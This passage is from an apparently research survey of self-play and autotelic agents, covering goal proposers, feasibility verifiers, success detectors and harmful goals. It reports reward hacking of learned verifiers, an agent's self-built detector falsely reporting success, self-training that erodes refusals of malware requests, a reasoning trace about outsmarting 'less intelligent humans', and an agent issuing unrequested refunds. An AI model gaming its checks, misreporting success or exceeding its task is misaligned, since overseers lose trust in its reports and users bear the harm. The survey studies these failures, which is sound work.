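Comparing the predicted success rate of selected goals with their success rate in later attempts can expose this error in a log. If predictions are about right for randomly chosen goals but too high for selected ones, selection is the cause. One remedy is to pull estimates towards the average. For example, if a goal succeeded in six of eight attempts and the average success rate is 0.3, adding eight imaginary attempts at the average rate lowers the estimate from 0.75 to about 0.53. Another remedy is to retest the selected goal and count only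 the new attempts. Li and colleagues describe InterEvolve, a system for humanoid robots that replaces its current reward program only if a new one wins by more than the usual run-to-run variation on a separate set of trials.

Selection adds to the overconfidence that language models already show about their own success, which *Blind Spots* (2026) puts at 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of computer tasks and 15 to 41 points on a harder set. A designer can correct the average by rescaling the predictions against real outcomes, which nearly eliminated one model's calibration error in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. But rescaling leaves the goals in the same order, and that order was poor. When the models reviewed finished work, they scored a success above a failure only 51% to 58% of the time. Asking several models doesn't necessarily help either. In 87% of cases,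 three models agreed before any work began on whether an attempt would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

An agent can also overestimate its ability by choosing easy starting positions. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents practised on a physical two-armed robot and reset the scene themselves between attempts. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row. When an operator then set up ten new scenes for each of the six resulting programs, only one program succeeded on all ten, and two succeeded on only four. In a task where the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position, 10 of the 64 starts set up by one agent required turning the block by more than 90°, compared with 6 of the operator's 10. Feasibility depends on the starting situation, so the log should record where each attempt began.

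### A proposer that trains on the verifier's score

If a designer rewards the goal generator with the verifier's score, training makes high-scoring proposals more common whether or not the score is right. Here is an invented example that uses the formula given earlier for pretrained proposers, in which training multiplies a goal's probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, with $\beta=0.2$:

| Kind of proposal | Verifier's score | Share before training | Share after training |
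|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable | 0.9 | 10% | 60% |
| Plainly impossible | 0.1 | 85% | 9% |
| Impossible but looks achievable | 0.9 | 5% | 30% |

The generator now looks much better because six times as many of its proposals are achievable. But it also produces six times as many impossible goals that the verifier can't detect.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) measured this effect in a robot's policy. The robot had to open the middle drawer, and a learned model called Robometer scored its attempts from camera images. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when the robot had failed by opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure was high because most failures were attempts that made no progress, which Robometer recognised easily.

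Training on Robometer's score raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Anyone who tracked only Robometer's accuracy and the robot's success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

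Luo and colleagues also give a way to predict the problem before training. A kind of failure will become more common if its average score is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. They used this rule on a block-stacking task to predict in which of three arrangements the failure would grow. After training, the robot stacked the wrong cube 69% of the time in that arrangement, up from 20%, and the problem didn't grow in the other two. Someone auditing a goal verifier can apply the same rule by grouping its known mistakes by kind and comparing each group's average score with the average for all proposals.

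*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) shows how a proposer can exploit a check based on agreement. A language model writes tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judges each task eight times. The reward is the share of verdicts that match the majority. After 30 rounds, the rate at which verdicts matched the feasibility the model had intended rose from 34% to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 48% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On a separate test with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, Llama's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56% to 63%, and Qwen's rose from 62% to 68%.

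The model never attempts the tasks in this loop, so eight identical wrong verdicts receive the full reward. The improvement on the separate test is the only evidence that the verdicts became more accurate as well as more consistent. That evidence is modest, because a model that always answered "unanswerable" would score 67% if the F1 score treats that answer as the category to detect.

Kale and Dhami also noticed during training that the model had begun to write very simple or very complex tasks, worded so that its verdicts would agree. They then filtered out near-duplicates, odd phrasing, and words such as "image" and "video", which make a task obviously infeasible for a text-only model. Filters like these remove known tricks, but the model still has an incentive to find new ones. Rewarding the proposer for the results of real attempts removes the direct incentive to satisfy the verifier,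 as long as the success detector is reliable.

### When the agent can fool the success detector

A success detector that wrongly accepts some failures makes an impossible goal look possible. If it recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly accepts a share $e$ of failures, the measured success rate on a goal with true rate $f$ is

$$\hat f=t f+e(1-f).$$

When a goal is impossible, $f=0$ and the measured success rate is $e$. Li and colleagues report that one vision-language detector had a false-positive rate of 26.1% on clips of a pick-and-place task. With that detector, an impossible goal would seem to succeed about a quarter of the time, which is close to the success rate at which Absolute Zero's rule gives the proposer its highest average reward.

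Training can then make the error larger. The agent gets a reward whenever the detector reports success, so it learns whatever behavior triggers that report. If the measured success rate rises from 0.26 to 0.90, the log records learning progress of 0.64, although the agent has only become better at producing false positives. The feasibility verifier trains on the same labels and learns to rate the goal as easy. More data of this kind raises the verifier's confidence without improving its accuracy.

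Wang and colleagues recorded a severe case in which the agent didn't have to learn any trick. An agent based on Claude Opus 5 was practising tasks it had set itself in simulation, with nobody to judge the results, so it built a detector for whether it had placed an object correctly. It calibrated the detector on 16 episodes. Three of these were failures, and in all three the object hadn't moved. The detector then reported success in 699 later attempts, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Each report ended the attempt, so the robot didn't try again. The agent saved the detector's result in memory as a fact, and every later session inherited it. This run scored 4.6% on the final test, while two runs with the same setup but without the detector scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

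Professionally built detectors do better but still make many mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to report success. Li and colleagues find the same tendency in other studies that report the direction of error.

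Agents that work with text can mislead a detector by describing what they have done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that confident claims of completion mislead language-model judges regardless of the actual result. *OSReward* (2026) includes a case in which an agent's account of its work outweighed the fact that a required command never appeared on the screen.

The clearest sign of these errors in the logs is that the detector's reported success rate rises while an independent measure stays flat. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent on a simulated nut-assembly task collected more and more reward without ever completing the task. An autotelic agent's log won't include an independent measure unless somebody adds one, for example by having people label a random sample of reported successes each week.

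Several changes reduce the number of false successes, though most have a cost:

- Reading the state of the world directly is usually better than judging a picture or the agent's own report. But Li and colleagues cite an audit of simulation benchmarks that found a checker counting a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin.
- A stricter detector also misses more real successes. Tuning the instructions for the pick-and-place detector cut its false-positive rate to zero on those clips, but it then recognised only 69% of successes.
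- Cropping images to the part that determines the outcome improved the best detector in *FailBench* by about two points.
- Before using a detector, a designer should test it on near misses as well as obvious failures. The agent in *SEAR* had only obvious ones.

### R-Zero and labels from a vote

When the solver's own votes supply the labels, harder questions tend to make the labels less accurate. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *R-Zero*. Their loop is like that of Chen and colleagues, but the solver answers each maths question ten times. The proposer's reward is highest when half the answers match the most common one, and the solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match it.

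Huang and colleagues took samples of the questions and compared the vote's answers with those of a stronger model, first GPT-4o and then Gemini. For a solver with 4 billion parameters, they found:

| Solver training steps | Labels correct, according to GPT-4o | Labels correct, according to Gemini | Average score on maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not measured | not measured | 42.6 |
| 15 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
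| 30 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 45 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 60 | not measured | 42% | 46.5 |

The two stronger models give different levels, so neither column is exact, but both show a large fall. The benchmark score kept rising for the first three rounds, so it did not show that the labels were getting worse.

The difficulty filter removes questions on which the solver's answers vary widely, many of which are probably ambiguous, but it also removes those on which eight or more answers agree, where the label chosen by vote is most likely to be right. The filter helped overall, as removing it lowered the maths score by 1.7 points and a general reasoning score by 4.5 points.

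Bad labels may not explain the drop at step 60. A smaller model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-generated data also reduces variety or amplifies the model's biases. A single model used as both proposer and solver did worse. By step 45, only 33% of its labels were correct, and its benchmark score had been falling since the first round.

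Labels from outside the solver avoid the problem where they are available. In Absolute Zero, for example, Zhao and colleagues run code to get the answer. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a later variant of R-Zero that gives the proposer some human-written examples and mixes human-written questions into the solver's practice. If neither approach is possible, a designer can at least have a stronger model or a person check a sample of labels every round, and stop training when their accuracy falls below a set level.

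### When the solver changes

Feasibility estimates go out of date because the agent keeps learning. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) points out that tasks chosen for a weaker solver can become too easy and take up training time without teaching the solver anything. An agent can also get worse at goals it hasn't practised for a while, so old estimates can be too high or too low.

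Estimates can still be out of date when the record keeps only recent attempts. If it covers the last 20 attempts at each goal, but the agent picks a certain goal only once every 100 rounds, those attempts go back 2,000 rounds. The goals that the selection rule avoids have the oldest estimates. Sorting the predictions in a log by the age of the attempts behind them shows whether errors grow with age. Yu and colleagues propose rechecking stored tasks periodically and retiring those that the solver has mastered. A verifier can also treat old estimates as less certain, so that they trigger a new test instead of a rejection.

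The success detector's error rate can also change without anyone altering the detector. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put a cube in a tray. They trained it only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, while a vision-language model judged the same attempts without affecting the training. Training raised the robot's success rate from 66.8% to 97.0%. In some of the remaining failures, the robot held the cube above the tray floor without letting go. The vision-language model accepted 31% of these failures as successes when they came from the untrained robot and 50% when they came from the trained one, because the trained robot more often held the cube below the tray's rim, where the camera couldn't see the gap.

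The robot was still safer to rely on after training, since accepted failures of this kind fell from 5.0% to 0.9% of all attempts. But an error rate measured on the untrained robot's failures would have been wrong for the trained one. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of attempts that are accepted failures and the share of failures that the detector accepts.

### Goals that the agent never tries

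When a verifier wrongly accepts a goal, the agent fails at it, and the failures lower the verifier's estimate of the goal's feasibility. The agent never tries a wrongly rejected goal, so it produces no evidence against the rejection. A learned verifier may still correct itself if the agent succeeds at similar goals, but not if the verifier rejects every goal of that kind. Wrong rejections can therefore persist long after the verifier has corrected its wrong acceptances.

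Wang and colleagues found something similar in the control programs their agents wrote. One agent set its robot a reach limit of 0.49 metres with the gripper held vertically. Tilting the gripper by 15° would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres, but the agent never retested the limit, and its program failed on two scenes that lay beyond that limit. Of the 116 tests that failed or partly failed, 87 did so because of limits, rules or motions that the agents had chosen themselves, typically after a single incident during practice.

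The verifier's accuracy record won't show this problem, because only attempted goals have outcomes to compare with its predictions. A better sign is a category of goals that the generator keeps proposing but the agent hasn't tried for a long time.

The usual remedy for wrong rejections is to have the agent try a fixed share of the rejected goals anyway. If it picks 5% of them at random, each one it achieves represents about 20 achievable goals among all those rejected, so these attempts also give an estimate of how many achievable goals the verifier rejects.

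Retrying rejected goals can be slow. If the agent has a 5% chance of retrying a goal in each round and succeeds at it one time in ten, the first success takes 200 rounds on average. When few proposals are achievable, most retries also go to goals the agent cannot achieve. In the example with 1,000 proposals, the verifier rejects 941 goals, of which an average of only 0.5 are achievable, or about one in 1,900. It makes sense to favour goals that the verifier narrowly rejected, or rejected based on few or old attempts, while still choosing some at random to catch the verifier's confident mistakes.

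Retries are also dangerous if rejection was the only safeguard. A household robot might never have opened the medicine cabinet because the verifier correctly predicted that it would fail at the child lock. The verifier had no information about harm, but its rejection still kept the robot away. A 5% retry rule would occasionally send the robot back to the lock, and once the robot succeeded, the verifier would rate the goal as more feasible. In the example above, the rule would release 47 rejected goals for every 1,000 proposals. If one in a hundred of those were harmful, the agent would attempt a harmful goal about once every 2,000 proposals. A designer who wants the benefit of retries therefore needs to add a separate harm check before each one, or run them in a simulator or another setting where a reset undoes the damage.

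## Goals that are achievable but not worth pursuing

A feasibility verifier with none of the errors described in the previous section would accept a goal exactly when the agent can achieve it or learn to. The agent might still spend most of its time on goals that are no use to anyone, such as moving the shovel in Forestier and colleagues' Minecraft world. Two experiments measure how much is lost this way. Each compares a filter based on success rates with the same filter plus a test of worth. Both come fairly close to having a perfect verifier, because a game's own code or a proof checker determines what counts as success.

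### OMNI

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues gave the first clear demonstration in *OMNI* (2023). (Jenny Zhang is not the Zhang of RATs.) They trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They took out the parts of the game that concern survival and kept 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe, which they counted as interesting. Then they added two kinds of distractor:

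- 90 boring tasks that repeat an interesting one, such as collecting two pieces of wood, or three, and so on up to ten;
- 1,023 extremely hard tasks, on which the software always records a failure.

Only 15 of the 1,128 tasks, or 1.3%, were therefore interesting.

The basic filter uses learning progress. At regular intervals, the software tests the agent on every task and adjusts each success rate for what an agent acting at random would achieve. It keeps a running average of these results and a second, slower running average of the first. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two averages, after rescaling to give more weight to changes at low success rates. With the settings in the paper, a rise from 10% to 20% counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 80% to 90%. The agent mostly practises the tasks with the highest learning progress.

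To test whether tasks are worth practicing, the software gives GPT-3 a list of tasks that the agent already does well, and GPT-3 labels other tasks as interesting or boring. The software then multiplies each boring task's sampling weight by 0.001. If the agent made equal progress on all 105 interesting and boring tasks, the boring ones would take up 86% of its practice on these tasks without this factor and 0.6% with it.

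| How the agent chooses tasks | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Interesting and boring tasks learned, of 105 | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 3 | 4 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% |
| Learning progress and interestingness | 14 | 82 | 78% |

These figures are medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time. Learning progress helped a lot because it kept the agent from wasting time on the hard tasks, but most of the 55 tasks the agent learned this way were repeats. The agent with the extra filter learned even more of the boring tasks, although it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can usually collect three pieces.

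The experimenters defined "boring" themselves: they wrote the list of repeats, and the sample answers in their prompt to GPT-3 label repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting. When they replaced GPT-3 with a hand-written rule that encoded their list, the results were almost the same. So GPT-3 could apply their definition, and doing so helped the agent. They didn't test whether other people would find the same tasks boring.

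In one variation, Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", and GPT-3 labelled them boring. But the agent had no knowledge of language, so it had to learn each wording from scratch. With these labels it learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 using learning progress alone and 389 using the hand-written rule, which allowed synonyms. After the experimenters told GPT-3 about the agent's limitation, the number rose to 393. A test of worth can therefore reject useful practice if it relies on wrong assumptions about the learner.

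### Self-Guided Self-Play

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on mathematics. The system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove 3,323 school- to undergraduate-level theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. If the solver can't prove a theorem, it gets no reward and has nothing to learn from. The proposer therefore writes an easier, related theorem as a stepping stone to each unsolved one.

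A third copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the guide, rates each stepping stone. The proposer's reward is

$$R=R_{\text{solve}}\times R_{\text{guide}}.$$

As in Absolute Zero, the solver tries each proposed theorem eight times and $R_{\text{solve}}$ is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all do. It is also zero if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. $R_{\text{guide}}$ runs from 0 to 8. It rises with the theorem's relevance to the unsolved target, falls if the theorem has redundant assumptions or a complicated conclusion, and is zero if the conclusion is very complicated.

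Suppose the solver proves each of two proposed theorems in two of eight attempts, so that $R_{\text{solve}}=0.75$ for both. The guide gives 7 to the first, which is relevant and simple, and 0 to the second, which is just as relevant but ends in a string of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". Their rewards before rescaling are 5.25 and 0, whereas they would be equal with $R_{\text{solve}}$ alone.

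Bailey and colleagues then removed parts of the system and compared the resulting versions by the share of target theorems each would eventually prove with unlimited computation. They estimated this limit by fitting a curve to the share each version had proved so far.

| Version | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Nothing | Fitted ceiling of 67.1% |
| No guide | The guide's score | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
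| Frozen proposer | The guide's score and the proposer's training | Worse than "no guide", better than plain reinforcement learning |
| No targets | The guide's score and the target theorems in the proposer's prompt | No better than plain reinforcement learning |

Without the guide, the proposer produced more theorems that the solver could learn from, but their quality was lower. More than 80% had conclusions made up of statements joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the average length in the targets. Anyone who judged the proposer by the number of suitably hard problems it supplied would have concluded that removing the guide was an improvement.

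The guide's effect on the ceiling is small, at 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems. Bailey and colleagues treat differences below 1.1 points cautiously, because the fitted ceiling varied by about that much when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The effect is only a little larger than that margin, which covers uncertainty in the curve but not variation between training runs. The full system was ahead at every point in training, however, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

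The figure for "or" conclusions is more dramatic but is weaker evidence of usefulness. Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions after reading generated problems and noting their flaws, and the instructions explicitly penalise "or" conclusions, so we should expect fewer of them. The number of target theorems proved is better evidence, since the guide doesn't control it.

Removing the targets hurt performance much more. In that version, the prompt asked for a theorem that was "interesting and mathematically meaningful", but the reward depended only on difficulty. The proposer supplied plenty of difficult theorems, but practising on them didn't help the solver prove more targets than it could with no proposer. This version also lacked the guide, so it should be compared with the "no guide" version, which beat plain reinforcement learning by a wide margin. Most of the benefit therefore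 came from showing the proposer theorems that people had already chosen, and the guide added a little more.

*CompassPlay* (2026) gives further evidence that equally hard tasks can differ in value. The method rewards the proposer for tasks that move the model's weights in nearly the same direction as training on a chosen reference problem would. The researchers tested it in Absolute Zero's training loop, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference while the model practised only on code. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 50.4%, compared with 47.7% under Absolute Zero's difficulty reward. A single run with no reward for the proposer reached 48.0%, so rewarding difficulty apparently did nothing for mathematics. The new reward's advantage is also uncertain, because its results varied by about 2.9 points between runs.

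After 150 rounds on the 3,323 theorems that Bailey and colleagues used, a version of CompassPlay that also rewards novelty had proved 2,031, and a method that rewards only difficulty had proved 2,010. Each was run only once, so that difference means little. The gain in speed is more noticeable, as CompassPlay needed only 93 rounds to prove 2,010.

### Where the trivial variants come from

Any achievable goal can be turned into an unlimited number of other achievable goals. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can learn to collect two, or to collect one and then put down a table. If a statement $P$ has a proof, so does "$P$ or $Q$", whatever $Q$ is. "7 is prime, or every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is easy to prove, because the proof needs only the first half. Renaming the variables in a theorem gives another provable theorem. A perfect verifier has to accept all of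 these goals, because they are achievable.

Filtering for suitable difficulty doesn't remove them either. Suppose an agent gets each piece of wood with probability $q$, independently, and has enough time to collect as many as it needs. Its chance of collecting $N$ pieces without a failure is $q^N$. For any $q$ close to 1, there is an $N$ that brings this chance to about one half, where the $4r(1-r)$ score peaks:

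| Chance of getting one piece | Number of pieces with about a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |

An agent can't exhaust its supply of repetitive goals by practising, because each time it improves, a longer version of the same chore reaches the ideal difficulty. Measuring learning progress doesn't filter out these goals, since the agent really is getting better at collecting 69 pieces of wood. In Crafter, the repeats stopped at ten only because the experimenters set that limit.

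If a goal generator picks at random among goals of suitable difficulty, it will mostly pick variants of old goals, because there are more of them. Training it on a reward for difficulty makes this worse, because rewriting an old goal is easier than finding a new one and earns the same reward. This probably explains the "or" conclusions. Adding an alternative to the conclusion can't make a provable theorem unprovable, but it gives the solver more ways to go wrong. The proposer can therefore lower the success rate with little risk of reducing it to zero, where the reward would disappear.

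Rewarding usefulness can also produce goals that are achievable but not worth pursuing. When CompassPlay rewarded only similarity in training effect to a theorem that the proposer had just seen, the proposer learned to copy that theorem, because no other theorem could have a more similar training effect. In one round, 77.5% of the theorems eligible for a reward were the original with different names.

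Rewarding novelty reduces copying, but it does not ensure that the new goals are useful. Multiplying CompassPlay's reward by a novelty score cut the renamed copies to about 1%. A proposer rewarded only for novelty also stopped copying, but its solver proved about eight fewer targets on average than under the difficulty reward.

How a designer measures novelty also matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3 with a measure of how similar two task descriptions are. The measure worked as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were all repeats, but did worse once the researchers added combinations such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", which require hardly any new skill even though they are worded differently from either part.

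*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in R-Zero's maths questions. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording in the same batch. During training, its questions increasingly required the same reasoning, even as their wording grew more varied and the penalty fell. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits, for example, may need the same equations as one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse has a model translate each question into a short program, then compares the programs. It also penalises similarity to questions from earlier rounds. A 4-billion-parameter model trained in this way averaged 52.6 on mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, above R-Zero's peak of 49.1. Like R-Zero, R-Diverse takes its labels from a vote, so its higher score supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion that R-Zero declined partly because its questions lost variety.

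Comparing programs works only for tasks that a model can turn into programs. For tasks with no verifier, Yu and colleagues list loss of variety as an open problem. They point out that proposers tend towards familiar, neatly structured tasks and neglect rarer ones, such as those involving subtle metaphors.

### Why a better verifier doesn't help

Suppose two households have identical robots and furniture, but one wants its books sorted by author and the other wants them left alone. The same goals are achievable in both homes, so a perfect verifier gives the same results in both. A robot that chooses its goals using only those results will behave the same way in both homes, and will act against the household's wishes in at least one.

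A feasibility check doesn't show whether a goal is worth pursuing, and *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for mathematics. Suppose a generator with a perfect proof checker is trying to produce valuable theorems. If several sets of theorems could be the valuable ones, and all lie within the same set of valid theorems, the checker's answers don't indicate which set is right. The generator has to learn that from examples of theorems people have valued. To show how easy it is to produce worthless theorems, Li, Han and colleagues wrote a short script that generated and verified an identity that simplifies to 1 + 1 = 2, though it involves the gamma function, the golden ratio and the Riemann zeta function.

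The same paper also gives a reason to tolerate some waste. Suppose the literature records 40% of all valuable theorems. For one family of cases, a generator that may produce only a finite number of trivial theorems can guarantee finding at most 20% of the valuable ones. If it may produce an unlimited number, the limit rises to 80%, even if trivial theorems make up a vanishing share of its output. These results describe runs that go on forever, so a designer can't use them to decide how much waste to allow. But they suggest that a filter strict enough to exclude every trivial goal would also exclude many valuable ones that nobody has thought of yet.

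One could object that difficulty is some evidence of worth. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this on Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs, whose contributors have listed 3,205 theorems as main results. This is a better source of labels than OMNI's because the contributors weren't taking part in an experiment. Ranking theorems by the ratio of proof length to statement length put a main result above another theorem from the same field in 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining many such features raised this to 78%, and adding a language model's rating raised it to 81%.

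Hard theorems are somewhat more likely to be interesting, at least in Mathlib. But every theorem in Mathlib is there because somebody thought it was worth writing down, so the library contains very few of the long, pointless theorems that a proposer produces when rewarded for difficulty. The correlation could easily disappear for those theorems. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a language model writes and improves the measure of interestingness. These measures led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than fixed, hand-written ones.

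### Interesting goals can still be harmful

OMNI and Self-Guided Self-Play both test whether a goal is useful. Neither experiment included a harmful goal that this test could have caught, because a boring task in Crafter only wastes training time and a clumsy theorem can't hurt anyone.

It isn't clear that testing whether goals are achievable and interesting would rule out harmful ones. In one OMNI experiment, GPT-4 invented tasks for an agent in a simulated kitchen. The prompt described interesting tasks as novel, diverse and at least worth learning, and didn't mention damage. The kitchen has a wine bottle, and a goal can specify whether an object is broken. For an agent that has only ever picked things up, breaking the bottle would be achievable and quite different from anything it had done before. Zhang and colleagues say that how to explore safely with such systems remains an open question,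 and suggest using feedback from people or AI systems to make dangerous choices less likely.

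## Goals that are achievable but harmful

A feasibility filter might still reduce harm by accident, if harmful goals were usually harder to achieve than other goals. Bayes' rule gives the exact condition:

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{passes})=P(\text{harmful})\times\frac{P(\text{passes}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{passes})}.$$

A feasibility check lowers the share of harmful goals among the goals an agent keeps only if harmful goals pass the check less often than goals in general. If harmful goals are as easy to achieve as the rest, their share stays the same, and if they are easier, it rises.

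### Incompetence as a safeguard

Suppose a household robot's goal generator proposes 1,000 goals, of which the robot can achieve 400. Fifty of the 1,000 are harmful, such as tipping a vase off a shelf, and the robot can achieve 30 of those. A verifier that judges feasibility perfectly accepts all 400 achievable goals, including the 30 harmful ones. Harmful goals therefore rise from 5% of the proposed goals to 7.5% of the accepted ones, because 60% of harmful goals are achievable, compared with 40% of all goals.

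The verifier rejected 20 harmful goals, but the robot would have failed at those anyway. If the robot attempts everything it can, it achieves the same 30 harmful goals with or without the filter. If it has time for only 100 attempts, it achieves more harmful goals with the filter. It would achieve 3 on average if it picked at random from all the proposals, and 7.5 if it picked at random from the accepted ones. The number of harmless goals it achieves also rises, from 37 to 92.5, which is why people want the filter.

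Making the verifier more accurate doesn't reduce the share of accepted goals that are harmful. A verifier that accepts 95% of achievable goals and 5% of unachievable ones would accept 410 goals on average, of which 29.5 (7.2%) would be harmful. That share is slightly lower than with a perfect verifier.

If the robot practises until it can achieve all 1,000 goals, they all pass the feasibility check. The harmful share falls back to 5%, but the number of harmful goals that pass rises from 30 to 50. Until then, the robot's inability to achieve the other 20 had protected the household from them. Nobody designed that safeguard, so nobody is likely to notice when it disappears, and someone who tracks only the harmful share will see an improvement.

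Those 20 goals may also include the most dangerous ones. People lock up medicines and keep knives out of reach, so a clumsy robot is especially likely to fail at goals that involve things people protect.

If the robot still attempts 100 goals, its improvement lowers the average number of harmful ones from 7.5 to 5. But a more skilful robot usually works faster, and if it attempts more than 150 goals in the same time, the average number of harmful ones is higher than before. An auditor should therefore record both how many harmful goals the agent attempts per day and what share of its attempts are harmful.

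### Are harmful goals harder to achieve?

Some harmful goals are easy because destroying something usually takes fewer steps than making it. Explorer-Zero's proposer could empty a shopping cart without knowing why someone had filled it. People make other harmful goals hard with locks, passwords and high shelves. They design these barriers to stop children or thieves, and an agent that keeps practising may eventually get past them. Its success rate on the blocked goal then rises, and a rule that favours learning progress will select that goal for more practice.

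Safety training can also make a harmful goal look infeasible, because a verifier that counts only successes can't distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability. Suppose a solver refuses a harmful task 99 times in 100 and otherwise succeeds. If it makes eight attempts, all of them will fail 92% of the time, and the proposer will then get no reward for the task. If the solver refused only half the time, the same task would get the top score under any rule that favours a 50% success rate. The solver would then practise the task, be rewarded for successes but not refusals, and probably learn to refuse less.

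A feasibility filter may seem to keep out harmful goals when those goals fail the check only because the solver refuses to pursue them. Whether they continue to fail depends on how self-training affects the solver's refusals.

### Safety before and after self-training

A direct test of the argument would label which of a generator's proposed goals are harmful and count how many of those the agent can achieve. The evidence so far is less direct. Absolute Zero, by Zhao and colleagues, includes an alarming passage about outsmarting "less intelligent humans." The model wrote it in a reasoning trace while working on coding tasks, and didn't adopt the idea as a goal or act on it.

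In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases in which an agent's self-improvement leads to unintended or harmful results. In one set of tests, they compared each of four published Absolute Zero models with the model that Zhao and colleagues had started from. They gave both versions harmful requests from several standard collections, including HarmBench (400 requests), SALAD-Bench (about 21,000) and RedCode-Gen (160 requests for malicious code).

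| Starting model | Safe answers, HarmBench | Safe answers, SALAD-Bench | Refusals, RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

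The smallest fall on HarmBench is only 18 requests, but SALAD-Bench is large enough that chance can't explain the falls there. Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero's training themselves for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps. The share of safe answers declined gradually.

Part of this decline may come from greater skill. The trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that misunderstands a harmful request will probably give a useless, and therefore safe, answer. The refusal figures are more informative because the judge scored broken or irrelevant code separately from refusals. These models refused only about a third of the malware requests before self-training and almost none afterward.

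Shao and colleagues studied SEAgent, an agent that learns to use a computer by setting itself increasingly difficult tasks. After this training, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions on tests with hazards such as phishing pages rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Its success at ordinary work in a code editor also rose, from 13% to 40.5%, so some of the increase in unsafe actions could be because it had previously lacked the skill to complete them. But SEAgent also stopped refusing some harmful instructions, which greater skill doesn't explain.

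These tests measure how a model responds when someone asks it to do something harmful or when a hazard appears on the screen, not which goals it would choose for itself.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model's share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 63.5% after self-play with Absolute Zero, but the cause is unclear. Shao and colleagues inspected the practice tasks and found only coding problems, with nothing explicitly unsafe. They then trained the model to imitate the correct solutions from self-play, without any reinforcement learning, and its share of safe answers fell to 52.25%. They suspect that pressure to do well on tasks is the main cause. But they didn't train a model for the same time on problems written by people, and earlier studies had found that ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken safety, so self-chosen goals may have had no special role. *SEABench* (2026), a benchmark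 for self-evolving agents, also criticizes the study for not separating failures caused by self-evolution from those due to chance or other factors.

A check that rejected every explicitly harmful goal would have accepted all of those coding problems, and the models would presumably have lost their refusals anyway. Designers who check goals for harm therefore still need to test the trained model.

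### Choosing actions by their success record

Another experiment by Shao and colleagues is closer to how a feasibility filter works. They gave language-model agents a record of past actions and how often each had succeeded, then a new request. In one case, a customer service agent's record showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explaining company policy only 2%. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a full refund and cited the success rates as its reason.

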